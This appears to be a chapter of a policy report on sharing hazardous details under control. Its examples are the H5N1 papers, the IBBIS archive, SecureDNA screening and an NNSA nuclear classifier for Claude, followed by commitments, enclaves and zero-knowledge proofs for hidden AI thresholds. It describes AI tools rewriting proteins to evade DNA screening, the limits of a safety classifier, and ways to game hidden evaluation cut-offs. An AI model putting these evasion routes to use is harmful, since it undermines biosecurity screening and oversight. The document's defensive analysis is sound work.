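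## Controlled access to hazardous details in biology and nuclear testing

A trusted reviewer reads hidden material and reports a judgment, but some people need the material itself. Scientists need a test's questions to rerun it, and health officials need to know what to look for when monitoring for a dangerous virus. Controlled access means giving the hazardous details to vetted people and publishing the rest. Biologists' first attempt to arrange this, made hurriedly in 2011, failed.

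### The bird flu papers

That year, two groups funded by the US government altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from birds. Health officials could learn from the papers that a pandemic was possible, but someone might also use them to start one.

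The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read the drafts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals. The journals were willing to cut the details if the government found a way to share them with the people who needed them. According to Holtcamp (2012) in *One Study, Two Paths*, *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for sharing them with every responsible scientist who asked.

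The government never produced a system for controlled access to the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* lists the questions it would have had to answer, including who would store the details, who would qualify to read them, and what would stop a reader from passing them on. Export law made such a system harder to create. American university research is normally exempt from export controls, but it can lose the exemption if the government reviews it for security before publication. Foreign scientists might then need a licence to work on it, even inside an American laboratory.

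Many of the people who could use the details of the H5N1 research were abroad. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks share virus samples under an international agreement that promises them some of the benefits of the research. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication, partly because restrictions might make those countries less willing to send samples. Secrecy could therefore have weakened the monitoring that the research was meant to help.

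The NSABB met again in March to consider revised papers. It asked whether the government had found a way to share the details and learned that officials were still looking for one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The two journals then published the papers.

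Accounts differ on why the board changed its mind. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency would take charge of passing the details to those who needed them. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives other reasons: the scientists had clarified their results, and the majority no longer thought the papers would let anyone cause harm soon. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper still would.

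Both accounts are probably partly right. The new information made the papers look less dangerous, but the board also had no way to share the details only with the people who needed them, so it had to choose between giving them to everyone and keeping them from health officials who might use them. Even the majority wrote of a "critical need" for a controlled system. The delay also created an attention hazard, because the dispute made the experiments famous.

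The Dutch government tried to control Fouchier's paper through export law. In March 2012 its health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send the details outside the European Union, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Fouchier applied under protest and got the permit in April. He could have faced six years in prison for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). But the government could only use the permit to allow or block journal publication, so it couldn't get the details to health officials while keeping them from everyone else.

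Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the permit requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether the government had the right to require a permit. The court reasoned that Erasmus had nothing to appeal because it had received the permit it asked for. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that the next scientist would have to sue before applying. That would be a poor form of appeal, because a court case could delay a paper for years.

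*Nature*'s editors decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing such details, and in 2025 their journal accepted a paper that used one.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that this software often missed them. The researchers worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins.

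The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw and told the DNA companies privately. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. Deciding what to publish took another year and a half to two years. Some experts wanted full disclosure, others wanted almost none, and the peer reviewers at *Science* asked for details the researchers had left out.

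The authors gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS keeps it in three tiers:

- the rewritten protein sequences;
- the sequences, together with whether the screening software caught each one;
- the computer code that produced them.

The authors decided what to publish by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. This let them include more in the *Science* paper than in an earlier draft.

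Any researcher can apply to IBBIS for access by giving their identity, their affiliation and what they plan to do with the data. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said in the podcast that most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should be able to get access if they have a reason to want it. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Anyone refused access receives a list of reasons and can reply if they think IBBIS got it wrong.

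The restrictions have no fixed end date. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over the archive if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft also funded an endowment to keep the scheme running. But the announcement doesn't say when the restrictions will be reviewed or how anyone would decide that the risk had subsided. A review every two years would be a simple improvement, because AI tools change so quickly that the data may soon add little to what anyone can produce.

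This scheme had several advantages over the one for bird flu. The authors supported it, had money for it, and could take their time. Most importantly, the DNA companies already had the fix, so keeping the data from the public didn't leave people unprotected. With H5N1, the officials who might have used the details to protect people would have had to wait.

The scheme's main weakness is that a critic who wants to check the work has to apply to IBBIS, which has a stake in it because Alexanian co-wrote the paper. The expert committee reduces this problem, but a refused applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS, and neither Alexanian nor Microsoft's announcement mentions an outside body that could overrule it.

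*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tested updated screening software on harder cases. The team used IBBIS again. In one of the harder tests, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The results are public, but the paper identifies the tools only by number, so a DNA company can't use it to choose the best one. Naming the tools might also have helped a criminal identify the weakest.

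Others have proposed tiers for different kinds of material. Crook and Pannu (2026) suggest five levels of control for the biological data used to train AI models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would set access according to how risky a tool is and how much control a user gets over it. NTI also wants access to be fair. It suggests that developers let people use a tool online, under supervision, instead of giving them a copy, which could open the tool to many more users.

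### Checking an order against a hidden list

SecureDNA, a free screening system for DNA synthesis companies, hides its list of dangerous sequences from the companies that use it, because someone who knew exactly what the list contained could try to get around it. The companies learn only whether an order matches. Customers also want their orders kept private, because a DNA design can be a trade secret.

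Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how the system protects both sides:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short, overlapping pieces. With pieces of four letters, the word BISCUITS would become BISC, ISCU, SCUI, CUIT and UITS.
2. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers. They apply a secret key and send it back. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a code that reveals nothing about the piece.
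3. The software sends the codes to a database, which holds codes for the dangerous pieces, made with the same key.
4. The database reports whether any codes match, and signs a dated receipt to show that the company checked the order.

Because the pieces are short, if the company could make codes by itself, it could make one for every possible piece and use them to work out the list. The database could do the same to work out a customer's order. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces anyone can check. No single server holds the whole key. In one version, any three of five servers have to cooperate, so a thief who broke into one or two would learn nothing about the key.

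If nothing matches, the search reveals to the database the length of the order, and perhaps whether it shares any pieces with another customer's order. If something matches, the search reveals which pieces matched, but not the rest of the order. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), an outside review, found design flaws.

The public knows roughly what the list covers. By default, it includes sequences controlled by national regulations or the Australia Group, an alliance of countries that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. It also includes viruses that scientists have described as potential causes of a pandemic. This resembles a capability threshold with a published definition and hidden test questions. But Baum and colleagues suggest that countries could one day use the system to screen for new threats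 without publicly acknowledging them, in which case a customer whose order matched one of those entries might not know that a rule existed.

The designers try to prevent wrongful refusals by removing any piece that also appears in known harmless DNA. They report very few false alarms in a trial on 67 million letters of DNA ordered from companies in the United States, Europe and China. Laboratories permitted to use controlled DNA can get a certificate that lets their orders through.

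A certificate doesn't help a customer whose harmless order matches the list by mistake. SecureDNA doesn't appear to have published a formal appeals procedure. The customer can complain to the DNA company, which decides whether to fill the order, but the company can't read the list to see whether the matching entry is wrong. Someone who knows the original list would have to compare it with the order, so the customer would probably have to give up the privacy the system was built to protect.

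As with the chemical plant rankings, nobody complains when an error makes something dangerous look safe. An outside tester can look for missing entries by submitting sequences that should match the list. Since August 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, has run monthly tests of DNA screening with partners including SecureDNA and IBBIS. Such tests can find missing entries without revealing the rest of the list.

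### Turning nuclear secrets into a filter

Anthropic needed help from people with access to nuclear secrets to find out whether its Claude models could assist a weapons programme. Much of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data, which most of the company's staff can't legally see. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Working in a secure environment, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude.

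They then wrote a list of risk indicators that the NNSA could legally share with Anthropic's team. These are signs that a conversation may be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

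The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts that Anthropic generated. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, which made 96.2% of its labels correct overall.

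Those figures also show that the test included few harmless prompts. The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of getting all 80 right (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.2). In real use, that error rate would produce 200 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations.

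The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't been told that it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, so this is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect a careful spy.

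Outsiders can't check whether the indicators leave out something important. Anthropic's staff can't fully check either, since they see the indicators but not all the secrets behind them. Only the NNSA can compare the two, and it helped build the classifier. An independent test by cleared experts from another agency would make the 94.8% figure much more convincing.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but none of them appears to have announced a classifier built with the NNSA since. A later Anthropic announcement about its work with the Energy Department lists the company's own classifier among past projects. There is also no public sign of a biological version built from classified indicators. Anthropic has its own filters for biological weapons, but a government agency with secret knowledge of biology might be able to improve them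 in the same way.

### How the four arrangements compare

| | H5N1 papers | IBBIS archive | SecureDNA | Nuclear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About four months of dispute, with no system at the end | A fix in one or two weeks, then up to two years to settle publication | Automatic for each order | A year of testing before work on the classifier began |
| Access across countries | Never settled | Researchers apply to an international non-profit | Free, with rules that can vary by region | Indicators shared with one American company |
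| Appeal | Dutch courts, which left the main question open | Written reasons and a chance to reply | No formal procedure apparent | Anthropic describes none for flagged users |
| Error correction | Any scientist could check the published papers | Approved researchers can check the data | Monthly outside tests | NNSA feedback and a second check on flagged conversations |

Speed depended mostly on how much people had decided in advance. SecureDNA can answer automatically because its designers have already chosen what belongs on the list. The H5N1 board had to judge the danger while the government was still looking for someone to hold the details. An AI developer could avoid this by choosing who will hold its hazardous test material before running the test. American biosecurity policy made a similar change in March 2012, when the government began requiring agencies to look for these dangers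 before funding research.

Equal access is harder to arrange. Researchers in poor countries are less likely than those in Boston to belong to a "recognisable institution", so IBBIS's committee will need to take the alternative explanations seriously. The NNSA's approach is even harder to extend. The United States is unlikely to share nuclear indicators with a Chinese developer, though both countries would benefit if Chinese models refused to help build a bomb. The NNSA could instead offer to test foreign models and report only the score, but it would have to be sure the score didn't reveal which questions mattered.

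The IBBIS archive is probably the best of the four to copy for biological tests of AI models. A developer could deposit its withheld questions there, and approved researchers in several countries could run them on the model and publish their own scores. The confidentiality agreement would have to let them publish scores the developer disliked, and someone other than the developer would have to hear appeals from researchers refused access.

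## Proving that a hidden criterion was followed, and publishing it later

An archive like the one IBBIS runs lets vetted scientists see hazardous details, but everyone else still has to trust those scientists. A developer or agency can prove to the whole public that it hasn't changed the text of a hidden criterion, and sometimes that a model's score fell below a cut-off, without publishing either. It can also promise to release the text on a certain date or after a certain event.

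### One answer and nothing else

Structured transparency lets someone check a specific fact about hidden information without seeing the rest of it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can check a suitcase for explosives without anyone opening it.

Sharing information to prove a claim raises three problems. People usually can't share one fact without revealing others, just as a driving licence that proves your age also reveals your address. Once they have shared something, they can't control what the recipient does with it. They can ask a trusted third party to look instead, but then someone has to watch the third party. All three problems arise when human reviewers check AI risk reports.

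Structured transparency has five parts, which can all be applied to a hidden threshold.

| Part | What it would mean for a threshold |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The developer never sees the test questions, and the tester never sees the model's weights |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out the questions or the cut-off from the published answer |
| Input verification | The model in the test is the one on sale, and the cut-off is the one set beforehand |
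| Output verification | The computer really ran the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the arrangement alone |

Output privacy is easy to overlook. Suppose a government hides a cut-off between 0 and 100 and tells developers only whether a model has reached it. A developer that knows its own scores could submit a model that scores 50, then one that scores 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range until it found the cut-off, which would take at most seven tries. The government would therefore have to limit how many versions each developer could submit.

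*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied these ideas to AI governance. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two early uses, one of which let outsiders study how social media sites recommend posts. But the tools work equally well for good and bad purposes, as Trask and colleagues warned in 2020, so they would enforce a badly chosen cut-off as reliably as a sensible one.

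### Fixing a hidden text in advance

Developers have changed their safety promises without drawing attention to it. *Silent Revision* (2026) traces such changes through published frameworks. In one case, a promise to delete a model's weights disappeared, and the announcement mentioned only that the developer was dropping a whole class of commitments. Researchers could spot this because they had both versions, which they wouldn't have had for a hidden cut-off.

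A cryptographic commitment solves part of this problem. It is a short code, published now, that lets others detect any later change to a hidden document. The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out an unpredictable text from its code, or find two texts with the same code.

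The formula is:

c = H(m || r)

Here m is the criterion, r is a long random number, H is the hash function, and || means that the two are joined end to end. The developer uses it as follows:

1. It writes down m and picks r at random.
2. It computes c and publishes it, but keeps m and r secret.
3. It tests the model and acts on the result.
4. When the time comes to release the criterion, it publishes m and r. Anyone can join them, apply H and check that the result is c.

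Suppose m is a pass mark of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the developer left out r and published H(65), anyone could compute H(0) through H(100) and see which one matched. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. A stronger hash function wouldn't help, because there are only 101 possible answers to try.

If r is 256 random binary digits, an outsider has to guess it as well. There are then 101 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁹, far too many for any computer to try. If r had only 20 binary digits, there would be about 106 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in minutes.

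The developer also has to fix the format of the pass mark. If m is 6 and r begins with 5914, the joined text begins 65914, and the developer could later claim that the pass mark was 65 and that r began with 914. It can rule this out by always writing the pass mark with three digits, as 006 or 065.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the standard names for the two properties a commitment needs. A commitment c to a message m is "hiding" if c reveals nothing about m, and "binding" if nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different messages. In the pass mark example, the commitment is no longer hiding if r is left out, and no longer binding if the format is sloppy.

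### What a commitment leaves unproven

If a developer published a commitment c on 1 March and later reveals a text m and random value r that match it, readers know that the developer had fixed the text by 1 March. They learn little else, so a commitment needs other safeguards.

| What c doesn't prove | How a developer could exploit this | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| That the criterion is sound | Commit to a pass mark that is far too high | A reviewer reads m, recomputes c to confirm that it is the same text, and publishes an opinion |
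| That someone ran the test properly | Test a weaker model, or drop the hardest questions | Commit to the questions, the procedure and the model's weights too, and have a witness or a sealed computer run the test |
| That there was only one commitment | Commit to several pass marks and open the convenient one | A public register with one numbered entry per threshold, and a duty to open every entry |
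| That the date is right | Backdate c | An independent timestamp service |
| That anyone will ever open it | Refuse, or claim to have lost r | Deposit m and r with a third party |

A developer could cheat by making several commitments. It could publish 101 codes, each in a different obscure place, with one for each possible pass mark. After the test, it could open the one that suited its model and never mention the others. Each code would pass a mathematical check, so the check would not expose the cheating. A register prevents this because readers know in advance which entry counts.

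The date is a more common weakness. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own pilot experiment. The researchers recorded the rule for judging the pilot two days before they ran it, but in a private archive, so outsiders had to take their word for the date. They plan to send a code to a public timestamp service before the main study.

The deposit matters because California lets developers delete the unredacted text of a safety framework after five years. A code is useless once m and r are gone, so a developer that plans to release the text after six years should be required to keep both until then.

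The National Security Agency could publish a code for its classified cyber cut-off. Officials would first have to approve releasing anything derived from a classified number, but if r is long, the code would reveal nothing about the number. Each change to the cut-off would need a new code, so the public could count the changes. The agency could also quote the current code in its letters to developers. Two companies that received different verdicts could compare letters to check that officials had committed to the same cut-off for both, but they couldn't tell whether officials had applied it correctly.

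### Anthropic's hashes of unpatched flaws

Anthropic used this method on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's new model had found thousands of serious software flaws. They could describe only a few, because over 99% had no patch yet. To let readers check some of the other claims later, they published hashes of 15 documents, including two attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw.

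Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which could be empty. The post doesn't mention adding a random number to each document. Leaving it out would hardly matter for a long exploit, since nobody could guess every character, but it would matter a great deal for a short file that only named the vulnerable program.

In a copy of the post from 17 July, all 15 were still bare codes. Anthropic wasn't late, because even a flaw it had reported on the day of the post wasn't due for release until 20 August.

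The company has since built something much closer to a public register. On a dashboard dated 2 November, Anthropic (2026) lists 7,349 hashes, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. It reveals each finding in stages:

- before it tells the software's maintainers, only the hash and a date;
- after it has told them, the status and the severity of the flaw;
- once the disclosure period ends, the name of the project and the type of flaw.

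If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list and is marked as withdrawn, so the company can't quietly drop findings that turned out to be wrong.

The dashboard counts 230 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and gives details of about 95 of them. They include flaws in the Linux kernel, LibreOffice and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. But the ledger uses a longer kind of hash than the April post did, so a reader can't look up the original 15 hashes to see which ones Anthropic has opened. Anthropic could fix this by adding the old hashes to the matching entries.

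Anthropic also takes the "date committed" from its own records, and says this date can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. A reader therefore needs an old copy of the page to prove a date. Each version of the page has a checksum, which helps show that nobody has altered the copy.

### A sealed computer for the comparison

A developer can't use a commitment's hash alone to show that a score was below a cut-off that is still hidden. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can compare the two. It encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a hash of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature to see which program will handle their secrets.

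Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. A developer with a secret score and an agency with a secret cut-off could do the same:

1. They agree on a short program that reads both numbers, reports whether the score is below the cut-off, deletes the numbers and shuts down.
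2. One of them starts the program in an enclave, and both check the signed hash.
3. Each sends its number in encrypted form.
4. The enclave releases the answer.

The developer could still send a false score unless the enclave runs the whole test, using the model supplied by one side and the questions by the other.

The first trials were small. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran one with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of public biology data stood in for a secret test. The process took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

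Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a public log so that users could later check that a chatbot was running the model that had passed the test. Their version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. They expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

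The first trial with a company's real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their questions. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, used unpublished prompts on subjects including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own set. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the model's answers either.

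This is an advance, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a lot. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker work together against the user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, and its services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of the model's code was secret, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Using a second cloud company would have made the result more convincing.

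The trial also used a small model on a single graphics chip and had no hidden cut-off. Larger models would need many linked enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they take that figure from Nvidia, the chipmaker, and don't report measuring it. They expect legal agreements and code reviews to cause more delay than the computing.

Enclaves can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that processes private messages in enclaves. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. An evaluator with a list of dangerous biology questions should want a similar audit before uploading the list to an enclave.

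Better hardware may eventually help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that would show each side only the final result of a test. NIST is now working with OpenMined to run evaluations that keep both sides' data private.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics instead of a chipmaker's honesty.

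Comparing two hidden numbers this way is fairly easy. Suppose the score s is 58 and the cut-off t is 65. To show that the score is below the cut-off, the developer proves that t − s − 1 is not negative. Here it is 6, or 0000110 in binary. The developer commits to each of the seven digits separately, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up t − s − 1. If the score were 70, the result would be −6, which can't be written with seven binary digits, so the proof would fail. The method needs commitments that people can subtract from one another without opening them. The hash formula above doesn't allow that, but other standard methods do.

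Whoever writes this proof has to know both numbers, so it suits a developer hiding its own cut-off from the public. If a government is hiding the cut-off from the developer, neither can write the proof alone, so an enclave is more practical.

Proving that 58 is the model's true score is much harder, because the proof has to cover every calculation the model made. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated proofs that a secret model had achieved a stated score on public test data.

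*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves that the result falls within a range the auditor has set. For a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times don't cover the complete calculation. The developer sees the questions, so the method doesn't suit a test that has to stay secret.

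A full test would take far longer. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system that needed 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token answer, which the model had written in less than a tenth of a second. At those rates, a million-token test would take about 25 minutes to run and 27 days to prove. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites another system that takes 150 seconds to prove each token from a model with 8 billion parameters, so a million tokens would take almost five years.

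Several machines could share the work, but cyber tests can involve long attempts at a single task, and the largest models are much bigger than these. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the method still needs research and development before anyone can use it on frontier models. For now, developers could use zero-knowledge proofs for the final comparison and enclaves for the test.

### The warhead problem

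If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each has to show that the objects it hands over are genuine without revealing how it builds them. Arms inspectors can know the pass mark but not the measurement, which is the opposite of the problem facing someone subject to a secret AI cut-off.

Suppose a treaty required each object to contain at least 2 kilograms of plutonium. A detector would measure the mass, an electronic filter called an information barrier would hide the number, and a light would show green for a pass or red for a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) call this the attribute approach in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They note that governments have preferred it so far, although it can miss some kinds of cheating. In this example, a plain 2-kilogram lump of plutonium would pass.

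This arrangement is better for the public than a secret cut-off, because anyone can argue that 2 kilograms is too low. An AI regulator could copy it by publishing the cut-off and keeping only the questions and detailed results secret.

But both sides have to trust the device. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* notes that an inspector could use it to steal secret data, and the warhead's owner could rig it to accept a harmless object as a warhead. The Google trial had a similar weakness because the company being tested also ran the machine.

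*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* describes a way to inspect a warhead without recording its secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons at an object and count how many reach the detectors on the other side. These counts would normally form a picture of the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture.

Suppose 1,200 neutrons get through a real warhead at one spot. The host loads 3,800 counts into that detector in advance, so the total is 5,000. The host loads every other detector with whatever count brings its total to 5,000 too, so a real warhead produces 5,000 everywhere and the inspector learns nothing about its design. If a fake lets 2,000 neutrons through at the first spot, the total there is 5,800 and the inspector knows something is wrong.

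The host could try to cheat by loading 3,000 for the fake. The inspector therefore compares each object with a reference warhead they already trust. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which object gets which set. If the host has prepared a special set for the fake, it has a 50% chance of ending up on the reference warhead and exposing the fraud. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. The exact chance of catching this kind of cheat is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

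The random choice works because the party under test has to commit before it knows how the inspector will check. The order of steps in the proofs by Liang and colleagues works for the same reason.

The method fails if the reference warhead is a fake, because identical fakes would then pass. An AI test has the same problem if the developer submits a weaker model than the one it sells, so users need a way to check that the two models are the same. The method's inventors, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, acknowledged in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that they still had to demonstrate a practical system.

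### Choosing a release date

None of these methods lets the public judge whether a hidden criterion was sensible. For that, someone eventually has to publish it, and three existing rules set very different deadlines for publication.

| Rule | When the secret comes out | Who can delay it | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US automatic declassification | Generally after 25 years | The agency, if an exemption applies | The models will be long obsolete |
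| The custom for software flaws | 90 days after the finder tells the maker, or earlier if there is a fix | The finder | Attackers may learn of a flaw before there is a fix |
| Anthropic's April hashes | At most 135 days after Anthropic tells the affected party | Anthropic, by reporting the flaw later | The clock starts only when Anthropic reports |

Twenty-five years is far too long to keep an AI cut-off secret, though it may suit the identity of a spy. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT about two years after releasing it. If the cut-off for a model like that were published after 25 years, it would be too late to correct anything.

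The customary 90-day deadline for disclosing a flaw works because it puts pressure on the software's maker. If finders always waited for a fix before publishing, a careless company could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. But a fixed deadline may be dangerous when there are thousands of flaws and few people to fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%.

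Under Anthropic's rule, the company also decides when the countdown to publication starts. The ledger has 2,262 more entries than Anthropic has reported flaws. Anthropic may have withdrawn some of these, but the rest are waiting for it to contact the maintainers. It has a decent reason for the delay, since people have to check many of the reports first. Still, when an AI company keeps a secret for its own benefit, the deadline for publishing it should run from a date the company doesn't control.

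A good release rule would combine an event with a date. Outsiders should be able to observe the event, such as a patch or the launch of a new model. "When the risk has passed" is too vague. The date is a backstop in case the event never happens or the developer delays it. Without a date, a developer could keep an old test nominally in use for years to avoid publishing the questions. If the developer needs more time after the date, someone else should have to approve the extension and publish a reason.

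The United States has used a rule like this for classified documents. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information told officials to choose a release date or event when they classified something. If officials followed the order for the NSA's cyber threshold, a release date already exists, and publishing that date would reveal nothing about the cut-off.

### Release triggers for each part of a threshold

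The periods below are suggestions, and people could reasonably argue for shorter or longer ones.

| Part of the threshold | What should trigger release | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, level of harm and ability | The threshold takes effect | The same day |
| Threat model | For the type of attacker, the threshold takes effect; for a specific route, a defence is in use or the route is widely known | The same day for the attacker; a review every two years for the route |
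| Harmless test questions | The developer retires the test | Two years after first use |
| Software flaws used in a test | 30 days after a fix | 135 days after the developer finds the flaw, unless an outside body extends it |
| Hazardous biology questions | Effective defences are widely available | None, but a review every two years |
| Cut-off | The developer publishes the result; if a government hides the cut-off from developers, it replaces the cut-off or the test | One year after first use |
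| Result | For the overall score, the model's release; for the breakdown, release of the questions | Six months after the test for the overall score |
| Safeguard | For the type, the threshold takes effect; for detection settings, the developer replaces them | One year after replacement for the settings |

The one-year limit for a government's cut-off is the most debatable. Developers might use an old cut-off to guess the next one, especially if officials change it only slightly. But a year gives officials time to write a new test, and developers can learn much less from the old cut-off if the new test has different questions.

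Some biological details may never qualify for release, because nobody can patch a laboratory method as they would a software flaw. A vaccine that protects against one virus may not work against a modified version. The trigger in the table requires defences to be widely available because even an effective vaccine doesn't help people who can't get it.

Biological secrets can become more dangerous with time, so releasing a method automatically on a set date might do more harm than releasing it now. A mistake would be permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. US classification rules already make an exception to the 25-year limit for details that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

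The public can still get some assurance about a permanent secret. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a code computed from the secret file and a long random number that is also kept secret. Without the random number, an attacker could guess a short entry, such as the name of a virus, and check the guess against the code. Every two years, reviewers from outside the company could read the file and recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed the file. They could also report how many items they had released and how many still had to stay hidden. If the reviewers never released anything, even after new vaccines and treatments became available, outsiders would have good reason to ask for different reviewers.
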